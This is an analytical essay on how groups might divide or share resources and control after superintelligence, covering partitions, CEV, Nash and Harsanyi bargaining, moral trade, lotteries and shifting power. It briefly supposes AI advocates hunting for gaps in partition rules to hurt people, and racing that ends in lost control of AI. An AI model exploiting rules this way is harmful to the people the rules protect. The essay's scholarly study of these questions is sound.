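Alexander's central government stops harms that cross a border, such as carbon emissions and unwanted broadcasts. It does less for a group that objects to what another group does within its own share. Someone who believes that wild animals mostly suffer can keep them out of their own galaxy, but will still object if the neighbours fill theirs with wilderness. A partition without common rules would also let every group torture conscious beings from the start, a freedom Yudkowsky feared a selfish majority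 might vote for.

Borders also fail when two groups need the same place, and giving each group more galaxies would not help. Some Jews would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and many Muslims would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

Trade could settle some objections. Forethought suggests that if most people care little about digital minds and could improve their lives with few resources, a minority that cares a great deal could pay them to do it. But the same difference in concern could also lead to extortion. In another example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he pays, he would have been better off if she had never existed. Alice could easily carry out this threat if she had exclusive control over her own share.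 Forethought isn't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would be stable.

The groups could agree on a short list of things that nobody may do anywhere, but they would then have to agree on some values, which a partition was supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander's scheme already includes such a list, since he couldn't leave the treatment of children to each colony. A ban on torture might be easy to agree on, but groups that disagree about which beings can suffer would disagree about what it covers.

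### Who gets a share, and who can leave

Dividing everything among the people alive now would leave later generations with only what their parents passed on. Alexander gives any new group a ship and an uninhabited island, which works only while such islands remain. If groups received more territory as they grew, each would gain by growing faster, and groups whose members could copy themselves digitally might grow very fast. Fixed shares remove that incentive, but a group that grew tenfold would have a tenth as much per person.

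Beings that can't ask for a share are harder to include. Yudkowsky would have let humanity's combined volition decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Under a partition, people have to make that choice at the start or leave it to each group within its borders. Forethought warns that people could design digital minds that never complain about servitude, so nobody could rely on those minds to demand a share.

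People born into a group may also want to leave it. In *Exit Voice and Empire* (2014), "voice" means trying to change a group through votes, complaints and persuasion, while "exit" means leaving it. Schemes like Archipelago depend on exit. Alexander imagines a conservative Christian colony where a couple's daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to the central government's embassy and get a free ticket out, and the government will destroy any colony that tries to stop her. Every child must take a class about the other colonies and how to reach them, and the capital admits anyone.

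Alexander himself doubted that the right to leave achieves much. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few move for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs, friends and families where they are. A community can also make leaving unbearable without forbidding it. His blog, Slate Star Codex, reproduces an account of Romani law in which purity rules treat all outsiders as polluted. Outsiders are prejudiced against the Roma in turn, so the community's court can enforce its decisions by threatening to expel people from the only society they could tolerate.

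Dividing space makes leaving even harder. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach the nearest large galaxy, so a free ticket out would not help an unhappy teenager unless each group's share included somewhere nearby for dissenters to go. *Stratified Utopia* also relies on "firewalls" that keep people in the inner layers from learning about the outer ones, so they could not ask to move there. To make up for this, *Stratified Utopia* proposes offering people a move to an outer layer when they die, if they would approve of it on reflection.

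The groups would also have to decide whether a share belongs to the group or to each of its members. If it belongs to the group, dissenters who leave get nothing and depend on another group to take them in. If it belongs to each member, dissenters can take their shares with them, which gives the group a reason to treat them well but also a reason to stop them from leaving. Governments are among the parties most able to start a war over superintelligence, and an authoritarian government might not feel safe with a share that shrank whenever its citizens left.

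## What each arrangement delivers when values diverge

A small example can help a government choose between a share of the resources and a say in a common plan. Suppose groups A and B have 1 unit of resources between them. Both have linear values, and each has a favourite use for resources that is worth 1 per unit to itself and nothing to the other group. If they divide the resources evenly and ignore each other, each gets a value of 0.5.

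### When one use suits both groups

Suppose there is also a hybrid good worth 0.8 per unit to each group. Neither group would choose it alone, because each values its favourite more. But an AI serving both would use all the resources for the hybrid good, and each group would get 0.8 instead of 0.5. Both groups gain whenever they value the hybrid good at more than half as much as their favourites. If no such good exists, a shared plan can only divide the resources between A's favourite and B's, which a partition already does, so merging adds nothing.

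Groups with separate halves could also get 0.8 each by promising to produce the hybrid good, but both would have a reason to cheat. If B keeps its promise and A produces its favourite good instead, A gets 0.9 (0.5 from its own half and 0.4 from B's), while B gets only 0.4. If both cheat, each gets 0.5. A single AI running the whole plan removes this temptation, provided both groups trust the AI.

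*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives a possible example of such a good. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched in a race to build the first artificial general intelligence, so each expects 50 points out of 100. If they instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, Tomasik imagines that each side might rate the outcome at 60. He made the numbers up, but the gain is plausible because the two sides don't care equally about the same animals.

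Even a perfect hybrid good can at most double what two parties with linear values get, according to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026). A hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources that was nearly ideal for a hundred different sets of values, and Forethought doesn't expect to find one in most cases.

### How the AI adds up two sets of values

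If there is no hybrid good, the result depends on how the AI combines values. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a weighted sum, in which the AI multiplies each party's value for a plan by a fixed weight, adds the results, and picks the plan with the highest total. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains why this is attractive. A plan is Pareto optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making it worse for another. When the parties have the same beliefs about what each plan would lead to, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum.

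Suppose A gets 1.01 per unit from its favourite use, B gets 1.00 from its own, and the weights are equal. Every unit that moves from B to A adds 0.01 to the total, so the AI gives A everything, although B cares 99 percent as much. Changing the weights doesn't fix this. If B's weight is more than 1.01 times A's, B gets everything. If it is exactly 1.01 times A's, every division has the same total, so the rule doesn't favour any of them. This happens because the values are linear. If each extra unit were worth less to a group than the one before, moving resources to the group with fewer of them would usually raise the total.

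Under the mathematician John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem, the AI works out how much each party gains compared with having no deal, then picks the plan with the largest product of gains instead of the largest sum. If both sides get nothing without a deal, A cares 1 percent more than B, and A's share is *x*, the product is 1.01*x* × (1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 0.5. The 1.01 raises every possible product by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the best split. This is useful because nobody has a scale for comparing how much a Muslim and an atheist care about the future. Under the sum, a group could win everything by claiming to care 1 percent more than its rival.

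Nash's rule also accounts for what each side could get by fighting. In the earlier example, A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. If *x* is A's share, the product of gains is (*x* − 0.5) × (0.7 − *x*), which is largest when A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, in the middle of the bargaining range. Maximizing the plain sum would leave B with nothing, so B would fight. But under Nash's rule, B can raise its share from 0.4 to 0.45 by convincing everyone, falsely, that it expects 0.4 from fighting.

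Groups that partition resources still have to agree on the size of each share, but they don't have to compare how strongly they care. Tomasik accepts that compromises will favour the powerful, even if that seems unfair, because the powerful would otherwise do better by fighting.

### When the parties also disagree about facts

Harsanyi's result requires the parties to agree about how the world works. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what happens when they don't. Critch had in mind two nations that might build one extremely powerful AI together instead of racing.

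In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second rule, but a robot with fixed weights on their values can't follow it. Whatever the colour, it halves the cake if the weights are fairly even and gives the whole cake to the same person if they are very uneven.

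Critch proved that an efficient agent must shift its weights as it learns, multiplying each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Three such results in a row would make them 729 to 1. The agent therefore gives more and more weight to both the wishes and the beliefs of whoever predicted better.

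Rivals who are each sure of being right would find this appealing. In the earlier case, where A and B are each 80 percent sure that everyone would come round to their own view, both would gladly agree to an AI that rewards the better forecaster. But one of them will turn out to be wrong, have little influence left, and want to break the agreement, so the parties would have created their own commitment problem. Guaranteed shares avoid this problem, but both sides give up the gains they expected from the bet. The loser of the bet would suffer less if its values were satiable, because an efficient agent would normally still leave it the small amount it needed.

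The proof assumes that each party knows exactly what the other believes and that neither wants to change its mind. Critch also warns that Pareto optimality isn't enough for a deal. An AI that served only Alice would be Pareto optimal, and some weights would leave Bob with less than he could get by walking away.

### When one group abhors what the other does

So far, neither group has minded how the other uses its share. Now suppose B abhors one of A's practices. A gets 1 per unit of resources if it keeps the practice and 0.9 if it drops it, and B loses 2 for every unit A uses for the practice. Nothing B does bothers A.

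| Arrangement | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bare partition, in which A keeps the practice | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Partition with trade, at the lowest price A would accept | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Partition with trade, at the highest price B would pay | 0.90 | 0 |
| Shared target that divides the resources evenly | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Under the bare partition, B gets 0.5 from its own half and loses 1 because of what A does. B would have been better off if the resources had never existed, even though it received half of them.

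Trade can solve this. If B gives A about 0.056 of the resources, A can drop the practice and still have 0.5, because 0.9 × 0.556 is 0.5. But B would gain even if it handed over its whole half, since it would end with 0 instead of −0.5. If the bare partition is what happens without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution gives B this worst result, because the product of the two gains keeps rising until B has nothing left to give. B's strong feelings about the practice weaken its bargaining position and make it easy to threaten.

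An AI with a shared target compares the two losses. A loses 0.1 per unit if the practice is dropped, and B loses 2 per unit if it continues, so under a weighted sum the AI drops the practice unless A's weight is more than 20 times B's. If everyone has equal weight, B is protected as long as its members make up at least one person in 21. A plain sum would give all the resources to B, because B's favourite use is worth 1 per unit and A's is now worth only 0.9. A partition with a rule against the practice gives the same result as the last row of the table, so much depends on whether A starts with the right to do what B abhors.

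Counting objections also rewards groups for exaggerating them. Suppose B loses only 0.05 per unit but claims to lose 2. An AI that believed B would end the practice, even though A would lose more than B gained. If B had to pay, it would not offer 0.056 to avoid a loss of 0.025. Yudkowsky's AI would model what people really want instead of relying on such claims, but a simpler system would have to rely on them. But payment is a poor test of how much a group cares when it cares a great deal and owns very little.

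B's objection also makes it more willing to fight. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting and B doesn't mind what A does, B accepts an even split unless its chance of winning is above 60 percent. With the objection, B fights if its chance is above about 53 percent. If A agrees to drop the practice for the least it would accept in return, B fights only above about 85 percent, because ending the practice is worth a lot to B and B would lose that benefit if it fought and A won.

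### Trading over moral disagreements

B's payment to A is a moral trade, which Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines as trade made possible by differences in moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause the other cares more about, and each thinks the world is better for it.

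Ord shows that even opponents on the same issue can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the donations would roughly cancel, both prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam. This works even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as well. Rebecca then sees the two original donations as worth $500 to her cause, so she should agree if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to gun rights.

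Governments already make deals of this kind about what happens inside their borders. In 1987, Conservation International, an environmental charity, bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return (Pelc 2025, *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*). More than 140 similar swaps have followed.

Pelc also explains why moral trade leaves people less satisfied than ordinary trade. Someone who likes blueberries is glad that other people prefer raspberries, because that leaves more blueberries to buy. Someone who thinks a practice is evil would rather nobody wanted to do it. Trade can reduce the practice, but the buyer would still prefer that everyone shared the buyer's values and no payment was necessary.

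Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election about trades over party politics and abortion, and large majorities were open to them. People with stronger views were less willing. The most common worry was that the other side wouldn't keep its word, followed by discomfort with treating beliefs as something to sell. When Pelc tried to make moral trade seem normal by mentioning that members of Congress trade votes, people became less willing. These are early results about fairly small deals, but they suggest that trade will work least well for the groups with the strongest objections.

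### Goods that everyone wants and nobody funds

Dividing resources among many owners creates a further problem, which Forethought illustrates with a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which they value at 1 and nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values at 0.001 per galaxy, whoever owns it.

If everyone acts alone, everyone chooses simulations and gets 1. If everyone agrees to choose flourishing civilisations instead, each person gets 1,000 (a million times 0.001). But a person who breaks the agreement while everyone else keeps it gets 1,000.999, so each is tempted to choose simulations and rely on the others. Forethought calls things like these civilisations moral public goods. Poverty relief and environmental protection are present-day examples, at least for people who don't benefit personally.

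Forethought first hoped that superintelligent AI would let people solve this with voluntary contracts, but concluded that doing so would be surprisingly hard. If a contract needs everyone to sign, one stubborn person can block it. If it needs only 90 percent, people will refuse to sign and hope enough others do. People might even alter their minds to stop caring about the good the contract would fund, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax its citizens, and warns against both a libertarian future of separate owners and a world of millions of independent states.

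A shared target avoids underfunding goods that many people value, because one AI decides how to use everything. Dividing resources among large groups would partly avoid this too, because each group could tax its own members to pay for such goods. But in Forethought's example, a nationalist who values his country's good 100 times as much as the common good would rather cooperate with a billion fellow citizens than with ten billion people worldwide. Goods that everyone values a little would then go unfunded unless the groups made a deal with each other, and with only ten groups of equal size, each could gain at most tenfold from the deal.

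These gains depend on people's preferences. Forethought notes that people today tend to give a fixed share of their budget to good causes, however much good the money does. If that continued, cooperation would make each contribution do more good but would not persuade anyone to contribute more. If people shared no goals, they would have nothing to fund together.

### Whether people's values will converge

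Yudkowsky hoped that people would agree much more once they knew more and had thought longer. Forethought doubted this in its 2025 essay. People agree about goods such as health partly because health helps with almost any aim. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfying desires would cure the same diseases. With better technology, the first person might aim for constant bliss with hardly any desires left, and the second might see little value in such a life. A hybrid good that suits both today could become a poor substitute for what each could have instead.

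Social pressure can also make people's values look more similar than they otherwise would. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put heavy pressure on it to stop. In 1890, its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Groups might face less of this pressure if they no longer needed each other's trade or goodwill.

Forethought also argues that people have reflected very little so far, so their values could still move much further apart. Two people who start from the same place and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. This comparison may fail if there are moral facts to discover, because reflection might then lead everyone towards the same place. Forethought replies that most people might find the true morality alien, so they might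 learn it and ignore it, or avoid learning it. If there are no such facts, people would choose their own ways of reflecting. Even two people who both decided to maximise happiness would need to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of mind has them most efficiently.

People in Yudkowsky's model mature together, which might bring their values closer than reflecting separately with different AI advisers would. But no one has observed people reflecting for a thousand years, so both sides rely on intuition. A group that expects its values to remain unusual has less to gain from a shared target, and may worry that other people's values will outweigh its own.

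### How many people should hold power

If values don't converge, the future will depend on how many people hold the resources and who they are. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates the best number of people to share power after an intelligence explosion, considering only how good the future would be. The estimate is between 10,000 and a million, assuming these people differ from each other as much as people picked at random today.

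The main model has three types of agent. "Bodhisattvas" hold the correct values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. Rivals also want vast resources, but for an incompatible purpose. "Easygoers" are satisfied with the Milky Way and its neighbours. In an auction, the easygoers buy the nearby galaxies and leave the rest to the other two, so the value of the future equals the bodhisattvas' share of the distant galaxies.

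If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a single ruler would almost certainly be an easygoer, and the expected value of the future would be 0.0001. With 1,000 people in power it would be about 0.09, and with 10,000 about 0.43. The expected value cannot exceed 0.5, because there are as many rivals as bodhisattvas. Forethought guesses that between one person in four and one in a million is a bodhisattva, and that rivals may be about as common. On those guesses, adding people stops helping somewhere between 100,000 and a million.

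Moral public goods give a similar figure. If each person values the shared good at a fraction *m* of their favourite, cooperation is worthwhile only when at least 1/*m* people take part. Forethought thinks *m* could plausibly be as low as one in a million, in which case at least a million people would have to take part. A larger group in power might also reflect better, because its members could challenge each other, whereas a dictator surrounded by flatterers might never hear a good objection. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first ten to a hundred people. A larger group is also more likely to include somebody who defends a rare set of values containing an insight everyone else has missed, and Forethought thinks this helps up to about 10,000 people.

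Including more people also raises the chance that one is a "destroyer", someone who would wreck the whole future if able to do it alone. Forethought thinks it is somewhat unlikely that one person could do this. If one person could, and if between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers, the best number of people in the main model falls to about 10,000.

Forethought stresses that these figures depend on guesses. They also leave out fairness and are based on the assumption that the correct values are linear. Forethought suspects the best number is higher. A few people who seized power together would probably resemble each other, so they would count for less than the same number picked at random.

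The model also assumes that people own resources separately and can trade them. If ten governments divided the resources, there might be only ten owners in the model's sense, or billions if each citizen controlled part of their government's share. A shared target for the AI could include everyone without giving any destroyer a share to misuse. But a bodhisattva couldn't buy distant galaxies under this arrangement and would depend on how much weight the AI gave to rare values.

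## Lotteries over control compared with guaranteed shares

Groups that can't agree on a plan or on how to divide resources could draw lots and let the winner decide how to use everything. A race to build superintelligence is already a lottery of this kind, because one side wins and nobody knows in advance which. Racing also uses up money, reduces safety and may kill people, so drawing lots could be less reckless than it sounds.

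In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) calls war a costly lottery and compares it with one that has the same odds but destroys nothing. Suppose A and B fight over a prize worth 1, A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the fight destroys a fifth of the prize. A expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting and B expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If they instead draw lots for the whole prize with the same odds, A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4. Powell compares this to two parties in a contract dispute who choose binding arbitration. If their chances are about the same as in court, both save the cost of going to court.

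Racing might also leave both sides with nothing, if they hurry and lose control of the AI. For example, A might end up in control with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.2. A lottery could split that 0.2 between A and B, giving both a better chance of control than racing would, as long as the winner then took the time to build the AI safely.

The two sides have to agree on the odds, though. If each overestimates its own chances of winning a conflict by enough, no lottery can satisfy both, just as no division could in the earlier example of private information.

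### A sure half or an even chance of everything

Lotteries and guaranteed shares both avoid the losses a race would cause, so the choice between them depends on how much a group values part of the resources compared with all of them. If groups A and B are evenly matched, they can split everything in half or toss a coin for all of it.

| How a group values resources | Sure half | Coin toss | Smallest sure share it would take instead of the toss |
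|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable: 1 percent gives 99 percent of the value | at least 0.99 | 0.5 | less than 1 percent |
| Value is the square root of the share | 0.71 | 0.5 | 25 percent |
| Linear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| Worthless unless it has more than half | 0 | 0.5 | just over 50 percent |

A group with square-root values considers a quarter of the resources half as valuable as all of them. Two such groups would both prefer any split that gives each more than a quarter to a coin toss for control of everything, so even a quite unequal split can keep the peace. Two groups with linear values would accept only an equal split or the toss. If each group needs more than half to give up the toss, no split can satisfy both, and the toss is the only peaceful deal left. Fearon had excluded this kind of case by assuming that neither side would rather toss a coin than take a sure half. Powell showed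 that some deal exists even then, because both sides prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds and added losses.

A government that mainly wants to stay in power at home belongs near the top of the table. If the Chinese Communist Party expects to lose power under an American monopoly on superintelligence, as IAPS suggests, an even chance of that monopoly is much worse for it than a secure share. A state that feels safe only when it is stronger than all its rivals put together belongs in the bottom row. So does a movement that sees no value in its law unless most of the universe obeys it.

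A group doesn't belong in the bottom row just because it objects to what its neighbours do. In the earlier example, B gets 1 per unit from its own resources and loses 2 for every unit that A uses for a practice B abhors. An even partition gives B −0.5. A coin toss gives it 1 if it wins and −2 if it loses, which also averages −0.5. But under the partition B can still offer A resources to stop, while if B loses the toss it has nothing to offer. They could agree before the toss that A will drop the practice if it wins, but B would then have to rely on A's promise.

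Shares are also much better when groups want different things. If a majority wants the Milky Way and utilitarians want every other galaxy, both can have nearly all they want by dividing the universe, whereas a coin toss for control would give each group only an even chance of getting what it wants. Similarly, in Forethought's model of moral diversity, thousands of owners who could trade did far better than a single ruler picked at random.

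Groups could also combine a lottery with guaranteed shares. Suppose each takes 10 percent for certain and they toss a coin for the other 80 percent, so the winner gets 90 percent in total and the loser gets 10. Expected utility is still 0.5 for a linear group and for a group that needs more than half. The square-root group's rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and the satiable group gets almost everything it wants whoever wins. Only a group that needed more than 90 percent would do worse than in a lottery for everything, so there is little reason to hold a draw that leaves the loser with nothing.

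### What the loser of a draw does next

Powell's point about prizes that can't be split, such as the Spanish throne, holds for any kind of fight. However complicated the fight, A and B each have some probability of getting the prize, and there is some damage. A lottery with the same probabilities and no damage is better for both. So there is always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, and the obstacle is that nobody can make the loser accept the result. Arbitration fails in the same way if the loser can go to court anyway.

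Whether a prize can be split may also depend on how people talk about it. Powell cites the political scientist Stacie Goddard, who argues that territory comes to look indivisible because of the way each side justifies its claim, and Ron Hassner, who finds that people see territory as less divisible the longer they fight over it. Leaders who describe superintelligence as a prize that only one country can win may therefore make it harder to share. A coin toss could in principle settle who controls the Temple Mount, but it is hard to imagine either side accepting a loss.

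In Powell's model, a group with linear values fights when *p*(1 − *d*) is greater than *q*, where *p* is its probability of winning, *d* is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys, and *q* is the share the group already holds. The loser of a lottery over control holds nothing, so any chance of winning is a reason to fight. The table shows the chance of winning above which a group would fight if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize.

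| What the group holds | Linear values | Square-root values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after losing a draw | 0% | 0% |
| 10 percent | 12.5% | 35% |
| 50 percent | 62.5% | 79% |

A satiable group that got 99 percent of what it wanted from a small share would fight only if it were more than 99 percent sure of winning. But a small share does little to deter a strong group with linear values. If such a group has a 40 percent chance of winning, it will fight unless it is guaranteed at least 32 percent of the resources.

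In the first example, the peaceful divisions between A and B give A 48 to 68 percent. A draw always ends outside that range, with A getting 0 or 100 percent, even though both sides were glad to enter the draw. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) make the related point that voting by lottery looks less attractive once an option that almost everybody rejects has won.

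The danger of a lottery depends on when the sides hold the draw. If they hold it before anyone has superintelligence, the loser still has its laboratories, its army and a reason to build in secret. If they hold it afterwards, whoever runs the AI has to hand it over if they lose. The builders could have the AI make the draw as its first act, so that nobody would learn the result while they could still resist. Everyone would then have to trust that the builders had programmed an honest draw.

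A lottery would have one advantage over shares. Once the winner controlled a superintelligence, the loser would have almost no chance of winning a fight, so the settlement would not depend on further promises. With shares, the strongest group has to keep respecting the others' borders, and Powell traces many broken deals to large, rapid shifts in power.

### A lottery that nobody holds

A lottery can affect a deal even if it is never held. Arbital explains CEV with the example of two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. You bring a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you find a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flip a coin to decide who wins. For larger disagreements, the entry borrows a model in which the parties bargain as though a lottery would settle the matter.

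Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed the parliamentary model for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote. Under ordinary voting, a theory with 51 percent of the delegates could ignore all the others. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that an option with 10 percent of the votes has a 10 percent chance of winning, although the option with the most votes always wins. Someone who was 90 percent sure of egoism and 10 percent sure of utilitarianism might end up living selfishly but giving some money to reduce the risk of human extinction.

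Newberry and Ord worked the idea out in more detail. Because every vote seems to carry some chance of winning, even a large majority gains by offering small minorities a compromise. They distinguish this from picking a random dictator, because delegates bargain before they vote and may all vote for the same compromise. But if bargaining fails, each delegate expects a lottery over control, and that expectation determines how much each side can demand.

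This becomes dangerous when the delegates represent people and a superintelligence will carry out the result. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for this unless they get a better offer. The heretics' delegates think those few votes have a real chance of winning, and would rather accept a lesser punishment for certain. So nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment, which could still be horrific if the AI can devise something far worse.

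Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023. Suppose 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 on a scale where heaven is 1 and an empty universe is 0. If the bargaining fails and a randomly chosen person takes control, everyone else expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than an empty universe. The 1 percent can therefore demand all the resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky wrote that this was reason enough not to start the bargaining from a random dictator.

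The result depends heavily on how bad the hell is. If it is 50 times as bad as heaven is good, the draw has an expected value of 0.49 for everyone else, and they would give up about half the future to avoid it. If it is only as bad as heaven is good, the expected value is 0.98, and they would give up 2 percent. The fanatics wouldn't always get the most that the others would give up, since they too would rather have a deal than a 1 percent chance of control. But they would refuse any deal they liked less than that chance, so the others would have to give them something.

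Cederborg's fanatics gain influence because the other delegates are terrified of them. Newberry and Ord argued that a theory can't gain influence in their parliament just by treating everything as high stakes, which may be true but doesn't prevent this.

### Whether such fanatics exist

One commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* thought that true fanatics are rare and that nobody would still want eternal torture after long reflection. The same commenter suggested that minds designed for happiness might be able to enjoy as much as they could suffer, unlike evolved animals, whose worst pain is much stronger than their greatest pleasure. The hell would then be closer to the 2 percent example than to Yudkowsky's. Cederborg replied that the procedure gives the most extra influence to whoever most wants to hurt others, whatever group of people the AI starts from.

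Another objection to Cederborg's argument was that human values are bounded, so an enormous punishment and an even larger one would seem almost equally bad. People would then have no reason to accept the first for certain to avoid a small chance of the second. This weakens the most extreme version of the story, in which the agreed punishment is almost unimaginable. But Yudkowsky's example only needs a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good, which bounded values can allow.

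Dropping the lottery would bring back unchecked majority rule, so Cederborg proposed a rule about wishes. The AI would ignore any wish about a person unless the wish expressed concern for that person's wellbeing or the person agreed to let it count. The fanatics could no longer threaten anybody, because their wishes about heretics would not count. The rule limits each person's say over others, so it moves a shared value target some way towards a partition. Designers would still have to decide which wishes are about a particular person, which is hard because almost everything affects somebody.

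### Giving the fanatics a share

Suppose the same fanatics get 1 percent of the resources for certain, instead of a 1 percent chance of everything. If they can fill their share with suffering minds, and everyone else cares about those minds as much as about their own future, the outcome for everyone else is still worth −0.01, because the other 99 percent of the resources are worth 0.99 and the fanatics' share is worth −1. The fanatics can still demand almost anything in return for leaving their share empty.

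A person who cares mainly about family and friends is much safer with shares. The lottery gives them a 1 percent chance of ending up in the fanatics' power, while behind a secure border the chance is zero. Fanatics who want to punish particular people living elsewhere could not use their share to do so, or to threaten them. A ban on torture in every share would protect the people inside. Groups could impose the same ban on a lottery winner, but the winner would control everything that might enforce it.

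Much then depends on how well people write the rules. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* would give every person a separate utopia and an AI advocate. Cederborg objected that if someone wanted to hurt others, their advocate would be a clever AI looking for ways to do it. He saw nothing in the plan that would protect an ordinary person from these advocates, even with perfect enforcement. Such AIs could also look for gaps in the rules of any partition.

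The fanatics have this much power only because the lottery gives them a ticket. A scattered 1 percent of the population would have almost no chance of winning an actual race to build the first superintelligence, so a lottery that copied the odds of the race would give them almost nothing. Equal tickets for every person would give them a 1 percent chance of control, and equal shares would guarantee them 1 percent. Another commenter on Cederborg's post pointed out that powerful states compare any deal with what they could take by force, and doubted that Russia or China would agree to such a procedure. Those states would more readily accept odds that follow power, but such odds would leave out most of the people whom both remedies were supposed to include.

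## Why a division of resources still needs a shared enforcer

States that judge a deal by what they could take by force will reconsider it whenever their strength changes. Suppose state A's AI programme is improving faster than state B's, so B would win a fight with probability 0.5 now but only 0.1 later. The resources they want to divide are worth 1 now and will be worth 10 later, when AI has made more of them usable. Whoever wins a fight keeps everything from then on, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1.

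If B attacks now, it expects half of 11, minus 0.1, or 5.4. To prevent this, A can give B everything there is to divide today, worth 1, and promise it a large share later. But A will later be able to get 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 = 8.9 by fighting, so B has no reason to believe a promise that would leave A with less. B can therefore count on no more than 1.1 later, and A may offer only the 0.9 that B could expect from a fight. Waiting gives B at most 2.1 in total, so it attacks.

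Both sides would prefer an even split if somebody could enforce it, since each would get 0.5 now and 5 later, or 5.5 in all. But the enforcer would have to hold A to the deal when A is at its strongest. At that point A would get 5 from the split but could get 8.9 by fighting, so the enforcer must be able to reduce A's payoff from attacking by at least another 3.9.

### Why fast progress makes deals harder

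Powell traced failures like this one to a single condition, a shift in power between one round and the next that is larger than what the sides save by not fighting. Here, A's prospects from fighting rise from 5.4 to 8.9, a shift of 3.5, while the sides save only 0.2 by not fighting. The table varies the size of the later prize and the losses from fighting, and keeps B's present chance of winning at 50 percent.

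| Later prize | Cost of fighting to each side | What B expects from attacking now | B attacks if its later chance of winning will be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | never attacks |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 43% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 50.4 | 49.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.5 | 5% |

If the prize doesn't grow, A can keep the peace by giving B some of the resources available today. If it grows a hundredfold, B attacks over the loss of a single percentage point. An intelligence explosion could enlarge the prize and shift power at the same time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that capabilities would grow so quickly that even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage. The last row is more encouraging, because even a large shift in power is tolerable when war would badly hurt both sides.

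The time between rounds of bargaining also matters. If the prize stays the same size, fighting destroys a fifth of it, and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, then under Powell's condition war is unavoidable when one side's chance of winning will jump by more than 25 percentage points before they can bargain again. A 40-point jump between two summits would cause a war, but two 20-point jumps with a new deal in between need not. Arms treaties often take years to negotiate, which may be too slow if AI changes the balance of power in months.

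A could instead give B chips or AI models, so that B never falls behind. This replaces a promise about the future with a transfer today, but A would have to give up its lead. The transfer could also strengthen B enough to demand more, a risk that Baliga and Sjöström call Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid off Danish invaders. They report that a series of small payments and short-term deals can avoid war if strength grows smoothly with wealth. A sudden breakthrough in AI would break that condition.

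### Shares that nobody enforces

According to Baliga and Sjöström, when everyone knows the balance of power and nobody gains by striking first, a split in proportion to strength needs no binding treaty, and so no enforcer, because each side prefers its share to war. But this split gives B about a tenth of the later prize, and B would go to war to avoid that.

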